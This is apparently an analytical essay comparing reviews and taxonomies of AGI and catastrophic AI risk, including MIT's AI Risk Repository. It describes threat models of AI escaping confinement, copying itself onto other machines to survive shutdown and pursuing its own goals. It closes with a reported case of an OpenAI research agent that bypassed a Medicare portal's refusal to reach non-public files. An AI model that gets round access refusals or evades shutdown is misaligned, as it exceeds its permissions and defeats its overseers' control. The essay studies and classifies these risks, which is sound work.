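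Everitt and colleagues explain why some researchers think they can say something useful without these details. They adopt Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They add Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If that is right, a brilliant machine would not necessarily realise that making paperclips is a foolish purpose and choose a better one. When a machine and a group of people want incompatible things in the same place, the more intelligent side will usually get its way, so people would lose to a sufficiently intelligent AGI.

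This argument applies whether the AGI runs a factory or a hospital, but part of its strength comes from how it defines intelligence. If intelligence means being good at achieving goals, it is unsurprising that the more intelligent side tends to achieve its goals. It is uncertain whether developers will build systems that pursue goals in this way and whether those goals will conflict with human ones. Everitt and colleagues also allow for exceptions. For instance, an AGI might change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because other agents would then be more willing to deal with it.

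The abstract argument is a reason to worry about losing control of a very capable agent. We can learn little from it about how or when this would happen, or what other kinds of harm to expect, and McLean and colleagues are right to ask for a specification for those purposes. They also assume that someone will create AGI, so an official can use their six categories to think about what might go wrong if that happens, but cannot cite the review as evidence that it will.

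### What other rules bring in

Sotala and Yampolskiy had no rule against informal publications, and their bibliography has 314 entries. McLean and colleagues found that fewer than a third of these were peer-reviewed journal articles, and that many of those articles were not directly about AI or AGI. A review limited to peer-reviewed journal articles would have excluded more than 200 of the 314 sources, regardless of their quality. But as with other narrative reviews, outsiders can't reconstruct why Sotala and Yampolskiy chose the sources they did.

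Everitt and colleagues wrote their review partly because the field had grown since then. For their list of safety problems they drew on research agendas, documents in which organisations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out what they think researchers should solve. Seven groups of problems appeared in several agendas or seemed important enough to list with them:

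- value specification, or getting an AGI to work towards the right goals;
- reliability, or making sure it keeps pursuing those goals;
- corrigibility, or whether it will cooperate when people try to correct a mistake in its design;
- security against adversaries;
- safe learning, so that it does not make fatal mistakes while it is being trained;
- intelligibility, or whether people can understand its decisions;
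- the legal, economic, political and military consequences for society.

Only one of the agendas, from the Future of Life Institute, was broad enough to include the last group. By contrast, McLean and colleagues devoted one of their six categories to law and management and another to the race between developers. The two reviews give different impressions of the main problems, and much of the difference comes from where the reviewers looked. Research agendas come mostly from technical laboratories, while the journals McLean and colleagues searched included titles in law and management.

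Everitt and colleagues also covered problems that had received less attention. For example, an AGI might create subagents to help with a task, perhaps by running copies of its own program on other machines. If people then switched off the original, the copies might carry on, and might already have made further copies. A reviewer who reduces an article to a phrase such as "loss of control" leaves out mechanisms like this.

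For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched much more broadly. They looked in Web of Science and Scopus for work on AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They narrowed the results with terms for the stages in a system's life, such as "design", "deploy" and "delete". They also followed references from 11 influential works to find important papers outside those databases. One of the 11 was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which the other team had to exclude.

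After removing duplicates, the reviewers had 2,666 papers from the databases and 117 from the references, and kept 383 in total. They excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to a very particular use. They sorted the 383 into eight types of risk. The largest group concerned noise and outliers (errors and unusual cases in data that can make a system fail). The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included papers on machines that rewrite their own code or bypass their reward signals, and the few papers that directly discussed existential risk.

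Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a broad field that continues ordinary engineering safety, and that people are wrong to equate it with preventing human extinction. They have good evidence that many researchers work on everyday reliability. The proportions are less informative, because statisticians commonly call a method "robust" when it copes well with outliers. A search for "robust" and "machine learning" was therefore likely to return a lot of work on outliers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the review also excluded most preprints and all of the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place.

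The number of papers in a group is also a poor guide to the danger. Researchers may publish much more on outliers than on superintelligence because they can test solutions for outliers on existing systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that including a risk does not necessarily mean it is likely or severe, and the same applies when many papers include it.

### Newer reviews

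*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) covers threats to whole societies or economies, following the definition in the European Union's AI Act. The researchers selected 86 of 1,781 documents and identified 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of those risks. The subject is close to AGI risk, but "general-purpose AI" includes systems already in use, which gives researchers much more to write about.

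*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the literature on existential risk specifically. The authors searched Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024 and found 233 records. After removing 45 duplicates, they judged 110 of the rest relevant from their abstracts, then excluded 29 of those after reading them in full, leaving 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each article. They call their work an "integrative narrative review", so a documented search does not always make a review systematic. They interpreted the material they had collected, paying close attention to metaphors and unstated assumptions.

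They describe a fragmented debate full of bold claims with little support. Many articles define AI by comparing it with humans, often through the Turing test. A considerable number connect loss of control with consciousness, sentience or some other inner state. One writer expects AI to develop motives when it becomes aware of its own mortality.

These are fair criticisms of those articles, but they don't apply to the argument in Everitt and colleagues, which requires a machine to be good at achieving goals, not to feel anything. Bareis and colleagues reviewed only indexed journals because they expected strict standards to ensure good arguments, but their results cast doubt on that expectation. If the strongest cases for existential risk are in books, preprints and conference papers, a critic who reads only the indexed articles may be refuting the weaker arguments.

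| | Records found | Kept | Search date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McLean and colleagues | 136, plus 18 from bibliographies | 16 | August 2020 |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 2,666, plus 117 from references | 383 | November 2023 |
| Bareis and colleagues | 233 | 81 | September 2024 |

All three teams published about a year or more after their searches. This delay matters more here than in most fields, because a review that appeared in 2025 included almost nothing written about the models people were using by then.

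Less formal reviews can be more up to date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) covers deception, autonomous replication and mass unemployment as well as extinction. *Global Impacts of Artificial General Intelligence and Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) is a conceptual review posted in July 2026, before any peer review. *A Systematic Analysis of AGI and ASI Existential Risk Scenarios* (Kumar, Li and Kruger, 2026) begins with the possibility that AGI could improve itself, causing an explosive increase in capability. That scenario was already central to the literature that Sotala and Yampolskiy reviewed in 2015. Recent publications can repeat old arguments, and a long bibliography does not show how many of the researchers it cites reached their conclusions independently.

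### Are the sources independent?

Whether an argument is sound depends on its premises and logic. The number of people who accept it is useful evidence of soundness only if they have judged it for themselves. Suppose a careful scholar is twice as likely to endorse an argument if it is sound as if it is not. If five scholars examine it independently and all endorse it, the odds that it is sound are multiplied by 2⁵ = 32. If four of them are repeating the first, the odds only double.

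Seth Baum, who wrote the 2017 project survey, also co-wrote two of the 16 articles in the systematic review, both with Anthony Barrett. Roman Yampolskiy co-wrote one of those two and wrote another of the 16 alone. No one else wrote more than one. The 16 articles have 25 different authors, so the overlap is modest.

In the reviewers' table of risks, the only two articles with an entry for goal safety are the two by Baum and Barrett, one of them written with Yampolskiy. An important category among the six, unsafe goals, therefore appears to depend on a single pair of co-authors. Many other people have worried about unsafe goals, including Bostrom, and several research agendas cover the problem, but the selection rules excluded most of this work.

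Besides Baum's count of projects, McLean and colleagues cite his finding that most projects had no identifiable engagement with safety. For their estimate of when AI will exceed human intelligence, they cite a study he wrote with Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel. According to Everitt and colleagues, that study questioned 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI, and people who attend such a conference are more likely than most to think that AGI is achievable. Few people were doing this kind of research, so the repeated citations of Baum are to be expected and don't suggest any misconduct by him.

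Narrative reviewers face the same difficulty with their own work. Marcus Hutter co-wrote both the AGI safety review and its central definition of intelligence. The review also discusses his AIXI design at length. An expert is well placed to explain his own theory, but the review is not an independent assessment of it.

Following references can add to the problem, because a bibliography lists only work that an already selected author knew about and thought worth citing. The method finds relevant work well but is poor at finding people who aren't already part of the discussion.

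In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied that conversation as a social phenomenon, examining online forums, careers advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into an "epistemic community" with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Its main ideas come from effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism (which gives great weight to the distant future) and the study of existential risk.

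They describe how a student might join a university group, read *Superintelligence*, discuss it on a forum and take a job at an AI company. If many researchers have followed this path, their agreement is less surprising than agreement among people with different training, though each may be a good researcher. Researchers can also share a funder. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many related projects through one fund, which dissolved when his company went bankrupt.

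*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes from this study a warning about "epistemic monoculture", in which a community relies so heavily on trust and reputation that everyone ends up thinking alike. It proposes that researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can challenge their claims. Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in depth and did not examine parallel ones such as AI ethics, so their study doesn't show whether AI safety is more closed than other specialities.

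Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* provides some further evidence. It reports that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to groups "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. Researchers, funders and company staff often know one another socially, and some are married. The article also quotes researchers who worry that most papers about AI "scheming" come from a small, close-knit set of authors who may over-interpret what they see. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder, so the publication had little to gain by exaggerating this complaint.

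Insiders defend sharing results informally because researchers who trust one another can do it much sooner than they can publish. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, says that even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, compared with three years in other fields. Some of the pressure also favours optimism. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its disadvantages.

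Peer-reviewed journals do not remove these influences completely. The study by Ahmed and colleagues appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. According to *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the introduction to that issue argued that a small group of wealthy industrialists limits what can appear in mainstream computer science publications. Still, McLean and colleagues' journals-only rule had the clear advantage of bringing in authors from outside the usual circles, including Narain and colleagues in a management journal, Nindler in a law journal and Pueyo in the *Journal of Cleaner Production*.

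Other writers may rely on a published review without reading the original articles. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists both the systematic review and the one by Everitt and colleagues among its sources. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness in AI and AI safety, wrongly attributes the systematic review to "Carey" and "Yampolskiy". It also gives the review's categories of risk as ethical, safety, societal and governance, but the review had six categories with different names. Anyone who copied that summary would spread these errors while appearing to cite a systematic review.

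### What happens to sceptical arguments

The systematic review was unlikely to include sceptics. McLean and colleagues assumed that AGI would arrive and excluded commentaries on the different views about it. An article arguing that there was nothing to fear would also have given them few, if any, risks to list in their table.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) reviews the sceptical arguments. It distinguishes "denialists", who dismiss the danger, from "skeptics", who accept some risk but doubt its extent, and classifies the arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". This classification assumes that the sceptics are wrong, as do headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion". Yampolskiy had by then been writing about the dangers of AI for more than a decade. The collection of arguments is useful, but readers have to judge the paper's replies for themselves.

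Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy defend working on superintelligence safety now, because the research may take even longer than building the machine, and superintelligence could arrive earlier than expected. They are replying to the common argument that superintelligence is too far away for this work to be worth the effort. A popular version of that argument compares the work to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. They quote a better analogy, in which people are already preparing to move to Mars and nobody has considered what they will breathe. Their reply, already strong in 2023, is stronger in 2026, when senior scientists at AI companies are asking for ways to control the pace of automated AI research.

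The AI researcher Rohin Shah made a less sweeping objection. He expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before any failure that could cause extinction, and thought people would learn from the smaller failures. He put the chance of things going well by default at about 90%. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that this is "not necessarily true", because nobody knows how fast AI will improve or how it will fail, and that it is prudent to prepare for the worst. Shah could agree with all of that, since a 10% chance of things going badly is ample reason for precautions. The disagreement is about how alarmed to be and what to work on first.

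Another objection is that many things must all go wrong before AI destroys humanity, so there is no catastrophe if any one of them fails to happen. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy call this incorrect, arguing that AI is already harmful and will become more dangerous as it becomes more complex. But the objection is about extinction, and present harms do not show that every step towards extinction is likely. A better reply would identify the steps and argue about each one, or describe several different routes to extinction.

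Michael Littman, a computer scientist, compared designing safety mechanisms for AGI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. He did not object to raising awareness or exploring possibilities, but thought it futile to propose specific mechanisms without knowing what AGI would be like. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy respond that the AI safety community, and "the co-author of this paper in particular", has produced many publications. That shows people can write about AGI safety, which Littman had not denied. Their better argument is that AI already exists and is developing continuously, so researchers can study its safety as it changes.

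Littman's objection is close to what McLean and colleagues found in the literature. They accept that AGI could be disastrous, but complain that most articles describe the machine too vaguely for a proper assessment. But Littman would wait for a clearer picture of AGI before proposing specific mechanisms, while McLean and colleagues want researchers to specify possible systems now and start assessing them.

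Everitt and colleagues treat disagreement more evenly. They set out the computer scientist Toby Walsh's reasons for doubting that AI will improve itself explosively. One is that faster computers need not become smarter than people, just as a dog that thinks faster will never beat a decent human at chess. Another is that self-improvement might bring diminishing returns. They counter with Bostrom's suggestion that an AGI could think up to a million times faster than a human. At that speed it would do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day, and people would find it very hard to control even if each thought were no better than theirs. They call Walsh's arguments "far from conclusive", but also say there is little consensus about whether AGI will be created or what would follow.

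## How AGI risks are classified

McLean and colleagues' six categories mix causes with outcomes, but other authors have tried to sort risks by a single principle. The best principle depends on the purpose, since a government deciding what to do needs a different list from an engineer tracing a fault.

### Sorting by response

Sotala and Yampolskiy sort the proposed responses to AGI, rather than the dangers themselves, into three groups. Societal measures deal with AGI in general and range from ignoring the problem to regulating or banning research. External constraints limit what a particular AGI can do, for example by confining it to a computer with no outside connections. Internal constraints are design features, such as goals that match human ones, that should keep an AGI safe even when nobody is restraining it.

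Suppose an AGI might copy itself onto other machines. A government could license the developers, an operator could cut the network connection, and a designer could try to build a system that does not seek to preserve itself. Classifying dangers by proposed response puts this one under all three headings, which helps an official see who could act. But the scheme leaves out any danger for which nobody has proposed a response. A long list of responses also does not mean that the problem is under control, because Sotala and Yampolskiy thought many of the proposals had serious problems or would do little good.

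### Sorting by cause and timing

Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016) classifies AI systems by when and why they become dangerous. A system can become dangerous before or after deployment. Three of the possible causes are external (deliberate human action, human error, and something going wrong in the environment), and the fourth is internal, as when a system becomes dangerous by repeatedly improving itself. Combining the two times with the four causes gives eight pathways. The fake-news example below comes from Slattery and colleagues, and the others are simple illustrations.

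| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On purpose | An army builds an AI to attack power grids | Someone uses a language model to write fake news for political gain |
| By mistake | A programmer gives the system the wrong goal | An operator gives a careless instruction |
| Environment | Faulty hardware corrupts the system during training | Faulty hardware corrupts a system in use |
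| Independently | The system improves itself in the laboratory and becomes uncontrollable | The system does the same while customers are using it |

The table is useful for asking who could have prevented a disaster, and when. But disasters often have several causes. If a programmer leaves a flaw in a system and a criminal later exploits it, the event belongs in two cells. The table also doesn't separate harms by size, so a rude chatbot and an AI that kills everyone could follow the same pathway.

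### Sorting by the system's power

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), argue that the main catastrophic risk from AI depends on how powerful the AI is. Before an AI can improve itself, the danger comes from limited systems and the people using them. For example, malicious software might disable equipment that a whole society depends on. While an AI is rapidly improving itself, the main danger is that it will escape confinement and gain power. Once an AI has taken over the world, the outcome depends mainly on its goals, which might be plainly opposed to human interests or well meant but flawed. It could also stop working because of a technical fault.

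Sorting risks this way is useful for testing precautions. A locked-down computer might contain a weak system but not a much stronger one, and Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that no one simple solution works for every level.

But the scheme works well only if an AI's abilities rise more or less together. Recent systems have been uneven. GPT-5, for example, has weak long-term memory. It is hard to assign a level to a system that is superhuman at finding software flaws but poor at remembering them. If Toby Walsh is right to doubt that self-improvement will be explosive, the middle stage could last for decades, and most of the danger could come from systems that people had time to study.

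### Sorting by the source of catastrophe

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), have four categories:

- malicious use, in which people deliberately cause harm with AI, for example by designing a biological weapon;
- the AI race, in which competition pushes companies to release unsafe systems, or armies to hand decisions over to machines;
- organisational risks, meaning accidents that come from complicated systems and a poor safety culture, as in the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*;
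- rogue AIs, which pursue a flawed goal, drift away from their original goal or seek power, and which people cannot control.

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks", by Hendrycks and his co-authors, divides the risks into malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Their causes are respectively intention, environment, accident and the AI itself, much as in Yampolskiy's scheme. The paper leaves out timing and gives competition its own category, which suits the events of 2026 better than a general "environment" heading would.

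More than one of the four categories can apply to the same incident. A company in a race might skip a test, miss a fault as a result, and then lose control of its system. An analyst who classifies this only under "rogue AIs" overlooks two of the three points at which someone could have stopped it. It is better to treat the categories as a checklist of contributing causes and tick all that apply.

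### How MIT built its repository

Slattery and colleagues used classifications like these as their data. On 4 April 2024 they searched Scopus and seven preprint servers for documents that mentioned AI, a word such as "taxonomy" or "framework", and a word such as "risk" or "harm". They gathered 17,288 documents, including those that experts suggested later.

Two of the reviewers screened titles and abstracts using software that learns from a reviewer's decisions and shows the records most likely to be relevant first. They stopped after 50 irrelevant records in a row, having screened 7,945 records and left the other 9,343 unread.

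The reviewers had chosen four important papers in advance to check that the software was working. It found three and placed the fourth several thousand records further down, which they attributed to a bug. When they switched to another model, the missing paper appeared within the first two records. The check exposed this problem, but it could only catch the loss of papers the reviewers already knew about.

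The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Of these, 21 came from the systematic search, 13 from references and citations, and nine from expert suggestions. Between May 2024 and March 2025, people recommended 44 more documents, of which 22 qualified. Fewer than a third of the 65 documents in the April 2025 version came from the systematic search and nearly half came from recommendations, so much of the collection depends on whom the team knew and who chose to write in.

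To be included in the database, a document had to offer its own classification of risks and apply to more than one industry and place. The team excluded documents about a single kind of risk, a rule they added after registering their plan. Even an excellent paper only about loss of control would not qualify, and its ideas could enter the database only if someone included them in a broader list.

One reviewer then copied out each risk with its description and page number, keeping as close as possible to the original wording. Headings and subheadings both counted, so a document with a privacy heading and four kinds of privacy risk beneath it could add five entries.

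The team sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis. They picked an existing scheme, tried to place the risks in it, and changed the scheme wherever risks did not fit. They ended up with two schemes because some authors classify how a risk arises and others classify the kind of harm. The Causal Taxonomy revises Yampolskiy's pathways. The Domain Taxonomy began as a 2022 classification of risks from language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind. That classification had no suitable place for many failures of AI systems, security attacks or competition between developers.

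The repository has grown quickly, as its own MIT AI Risk Repository update and the abstract of the Slattery and colleagues journal article record:

| Version | Frameworks | Risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | 43 | 777 |
| December 2024 | 56 | About 1,100 |
| April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 |
| December 2025 | 74 | More than 1,700 |
| Journal article, March 2026 | 74 | 1,725 |

The total more than doubled in under two years, but the 948 added entries are not all new dangers. The original 43 frameworks supplied about 18 entries each. The nine added in April 2025 supplied about 600, or 67 each, largely because some authors divide their subject much more finely than others. Readers need to check which version a figure comes from, because the abstract posted with the April 2025 paper still gives the 2024 figures from Slattery and colleagues.

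### Entity, intent and timing

The Causal Taxonomy classifies risks by entity, intent and timing, each with an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases. Entity refers to whether a human's or an AI's decision or action causes the risk. Intent refers to whether the outcome is an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. Timing refers to whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. The team considered a product deployed once end users, and not just developers, were using it.

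Of the 1,612 entries in the April 2025 version, coders could classify 1,390. Another 135 were too vague, and 87 were not risks under the team's definition. The shares below also include real events. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives the results of Simon Mylius's automatic classification of 988 reported incidents under the same scheme.

| | Listed risks, August 2024 | Listed risks, April 2025 | Reported incidents |
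| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caused by AI | 51% | 41% | 71% |
| Caused by humans | 34% | 39% | 28% |
| Other cause | 15% | 20% | 1% |
| Intentional | 35% | 34% | 42% |
| Unintentional | 37% | 35% | 57% |
| Other intent | 27% | 31% | 1% |
| Before deployment | 10% | 13% | 2% |
| After deployment | 65% | 62% | 97% |
| Other timing | 24% | 25% | 1% |

Between the two versions, the share of risks that authors attributed to AI fell by ten percentage points because the team had added 22 documents that described risks differently.

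ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* drew two conclusions that the 2024 figures do not support: that "it's the machine's fault" and that nobody knew what would happen until it did. The coders recorded who appeared to be responsible in the author's sentence. An author who thinks that careless developers cause biased AI may still write "the model generates" biased text, and a coder would then enter AI as the cause. The timing figure does not measure foresight, because someone had to foresee each risk for it to be listed.

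The most common combination, at 18% of the entries, is a human deliberately causing harm after deployment. The next most common, at 15%, is an AI unintentionally causing harm after deployment. A policy that addresses only one of these combinations would miss a large share of the listed risks.

The intent column is the most revealing for the AGI literature. The coders found neither intentional nor unintentional risks in McLean and colleagues' review, so they put every risk they could code under "other". This fits the reviewers' complaint that most articles about AGI never describe the system's goals.

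One person coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. Slattery and colleagues accept that this could introduce errors and bias. They measured agreement when choosing documents, and two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 trial cases, but that is a different task from deciding whether a risk is intentional. A second coder would have to do well to be convincing. If two people assigned intent at random, in the proportions found in April 2025, they would still agree about a third of the time:

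0.34² + 0.35² + 0.31² ≈ 0.33

For timing, where one answer is much more common than the others, they would agree 46% of the time by luck.

### Seven domains and 24 subdomains

The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm. The descriptions here are shortened from the MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, and the last column gives the shares from the first version.

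| Domain | Subdomains | Documents covering it, August 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 71% |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses and attacks | 68% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared reality | 44% |
| Malicious actors | Disinformation, surveillance and influence; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and manipulation | 68% |
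| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | 41% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competition between developers; governance failure; environmental harm | 73% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 76% |

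The first version had 23 subdomains. In April 2025, the team added multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact. By then, 76% of the documents covered socioeconomic and environmental harms, the most for any domain. AI system safety appeared in 75%, and misinformation appeared in 46%, the fewest. AI system safety made up 26% of the individual entries and misinformation only 4%.

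The AI safety domain includes ordinary unreliability, so the three-quarters of documents that cover it are not necessarily about AGI escaping human control. In April 2025, lack of capability or robustness made up 9% of all entries and AI pursuing its own goals made up 7%. Only four of the 65 documents were specifically about AGI, compared with 11 about large language models, and 26 did not define the kind of AI they covered.

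The most thorough framework covered 16 of the 23 risk subdomains. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, announced in 2024 that even this framework overlooked about 30% of the risks. That popular figure is the share of subdomains missed, not of individual risks, and a document can cover a subdomain with a single sentence. In April 2025, the fullest document covered 19 of 24 subdomains, and the median was eight.

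Each entry goes into the one subdomain that fits it best, even if it could belong in several. A warning about AI-written propaganda might be filed under misinformation or malicious use, so someone interested in propaganda has to search both. The numbering also varies. In the April 2025 paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, but the repository's website has them the other way round. Anyone who joins two datasets by number alone could therefore mislabel fraud risks as cyberattack and weapons risks.

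The Domain Taxonomy also fits some older schemes badly. The coders found that the overview by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside covered six subdomains: influence at scale, weapons, concentration of power, competition, governance failure and AI pursuing its own goals. None of these is about accidents inside a company with a poor safety culture, which is one of the overview's four categories. Governance failure comes closest, but its definition is mainly about regulation and oversight failing to keep up with AI.

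### Why a common entry need not be a serious risk

Most technical definitions of risk combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The repository does not include either estimate. Only eight of the 65 documents it included in April 2025 defined "risk", and Slattery and colleagues warn that including an entry does not mean they endorse its importance. Finding out which risks deserve priority requires a separate study, such as the survey of experts that MIT has since conducted.

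The number of entries for a risk depends partly on how finely authors divide it, which has nothing to do with how dangerous it is. In April 2025, multi-agent risks appeared in only 5% of the documents but made up 3% of the entries, while competition between developers appeared in 21% of the documents but made up just 1% of the entries. A few authors had divided multi-agent risks into many parts, while most of those who mentioned competition wrote only a line or two about it. A race between companies may still be among the most serious problems on the list, since it can make many of the others worse.

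A risk can also appear in many lists because researchers can study it on existing systems, as many papers do with outliers, or because it has already happened to many people. Unfair discrimination appears in many lists for both reasons.

Fraud, scams and manipulation made up 4% of the listed risks in August 2024 but about 20% of the 988 classified incidents. Lack of capability or robustness accounted for 253 of the 261 incidents in the AI safety domain, so at most eight incidents, under 1% of the total, could have been cases of an AI pursuing its own goals, compared with 7% of the listed risks.

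This comparison gives some support to sceptics who think writers on AI have exaggerated the danger of systems with goals of their own, but only for the systems in the incident reports. It does little to settle the argument about more capable systems, which are the subject of the worst predictions. Incident reports contain only events that have already happened and that somebody noticed, and an automatic classifier might label a system that worked around its instructions as merely unreliable.

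Another problem is that some judgements appear in the database more than once. It contains three documents led by Weidinger, from 2021, 2022 and 2023. The first two come from the same project, and the coders assigned them to exactly the same 13 subdomains. Anyone counting documents would find two sources for each of these 13 kinds of risk, but they represent roughly one team's judgement. The Domain Taxonomy also started from the 2022 document, which helps explain why so many entries fit its categories.

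The overlap goes well beyond one team. Narrative review of existing literature was the most common method, used in 20 of the 65 documents. A risk first described in one paper could be repeated in several such reviews and so appear in the repository as several entries. The repository also includes the reviews by McLean and colleagues and by Everitt and colleagues, so citing those reviews and the repository as evidence for the same danger partly counts the same work twice.

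The repository remains just as useful for its creators' purpose. Neil Thompson, one of them, told ITPro that it was a checklist for noticing when organisations all concentrate on one risk and overlook others of similar importance. A single mention of a risk is enough for that purpose, because a company could read down the list and ask whether it had considered each item.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

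A real event shows how much a risk's classification depends on the scheme and on the person applying it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) calls the agent a research model and dates the access to 18 June.

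According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. The portal refused the agent's request for information, and the agent bypassed the refusal. Officials said the portal held combined statistics, not individual patients' records, and OpenAI said its review found no evidence that anyone's records had been exposed. The company learned of the access in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Its first message went to a general email inbox.

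The table gives a defensible classification under three of the schemes, together with the strongest alternative.

| Scheme | Classification | Main alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yampolskiy's pathways | By mistake, before deployment | Independently, before deployment |
| Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's sources | Rogue AI | Organisational risk |
| MIT's two taxonomies | AI, intentional, before deployment; AI pursuing its own goals | Human, unintentional, before deployment; dangerous capabilities |

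In Yampolskiy's scheme, "on purpose" refers to people's intentions, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agent to break into the portal. That leaves "by mistake", meaning an error by the developers, and "independently", meaning a danger that came from the system itself. "By mistake" seems to fit the public evidence better, because the agent was trying to answer the question OpenAI gave it, and its behavior can be explained without supposing it had acquired a new purpose. If investigators found that the model had learned during training to treat refusals as obstacles, the case for "independently" would be stronger, although a critic could still call the training a mistake.

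The label "before deployment" is correct under MIT's rule because end users were not using the research model, but it is rather misleading because the agent had reached a real government website. Nearly all the incidents in the automatic classification happened after deployment. An analyst who looked only at those, assuming that systems still in the laboratory could not affect outsiders, would miss this case.

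How the breach is classified under Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's four categories depends on which part of it seems most important. The access itself looks like a mild case of a rogue AI, because a system did something that its developers had not wanted and did not stop in time. OpenAI's delay of weeks before telling anyone looks more like an organisational failure. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes delays and worries in Canberra, based on emails and texts. The four categories concern the sources of AI catastrophe, so a victim's failure to notice a breach does not fit naturally into any of them.

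The MIT scheme allows more detail, but a coder has to choose one subdomain. The best fit is the subdomain for AI pursuing its own goals, because it includes systems that act against their designers' wishes. The one for dangerous capabilities is possible, since getting past a website's restrictions is a kind of cyber-offence. The subdomain for cyberattacks does not fit because it covers people using AI to attack something, and no person had chosen this target. The subdomain for security weaknesses does not fit either, because it covers weaknesses in AI systems and the tools for making them, and the weakness here was in a government portal.

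Intent is the hardest part of a risk to classify. Albanese said that the agent had met clear barriers meaning "no" and had not accepted that answer, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian site bzh.life that cites Reuters. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend". Both statements may be true, since Albanese was describing the agent's behaviour and OpenAI its own intentions.

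MIT's definition partly resolves this. An intentional outcome is one that an entity expects when it pursues a goal, so the code depends on which entity is chosen. The code is "intentional" if the entity is the AI, because getting the files was apparently the expected result of looking for a way to get them, and "unintentional" if the entity is OpenAI. A coder who entered "AI" and "unintentional" because the company had not wanted the outcome would be classifying the AI's action by the company's intent. In the April 2025 version, 49% of the risks about AI pursuing its own goals had the code "AI, intentional", and 4% had "human, unintentional".

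Some coders would choose "other" because they think a language model does not expect anything. But they can use the scheme without settling whether machines have minds, because "expected" could just mean that the system selected the action for its likely result. Even then, they would need to know whether the agent had interpreted the refusal as a prohibition or as a technical fault, like a broken link. Trying another door because the first one is stuck is different from trying it after reading a "no entry" sign. The agent's records might help coders tell which happened, though a model's account of its own reasoning may not be accurate.

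The repository's coders work from the wording of a report and try not to infer intent. A coder who had only Albanese's statement would probably enter "AI, intentional", while one who had only OpenAI's would enter "unintentional". Both could follow the rules and still disagree because they had read different press reports. For an event still under investigation, coders could honestly enter "other" until they have better evidence.

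The label "human, unintentional" directs attention to how OpenAI had set up its training and what access it had given the agent, while "AI, intentional" directs it to what the model had learned to do when someone refused it. OpenAI may need to fix both. Sotala and Yampolskiy's scheme is helpful here because it separates a system's internal design from external constraints on it, such as the portal's refusal, which failed.

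All three classifications would have been the same if the portal had held the medical records of all 27 million Australians and the agent had taken them, because the cause, timing, source and domain would not have changed. Anyone using the classifications to decide how much to worry would also have to find out what was in the files.

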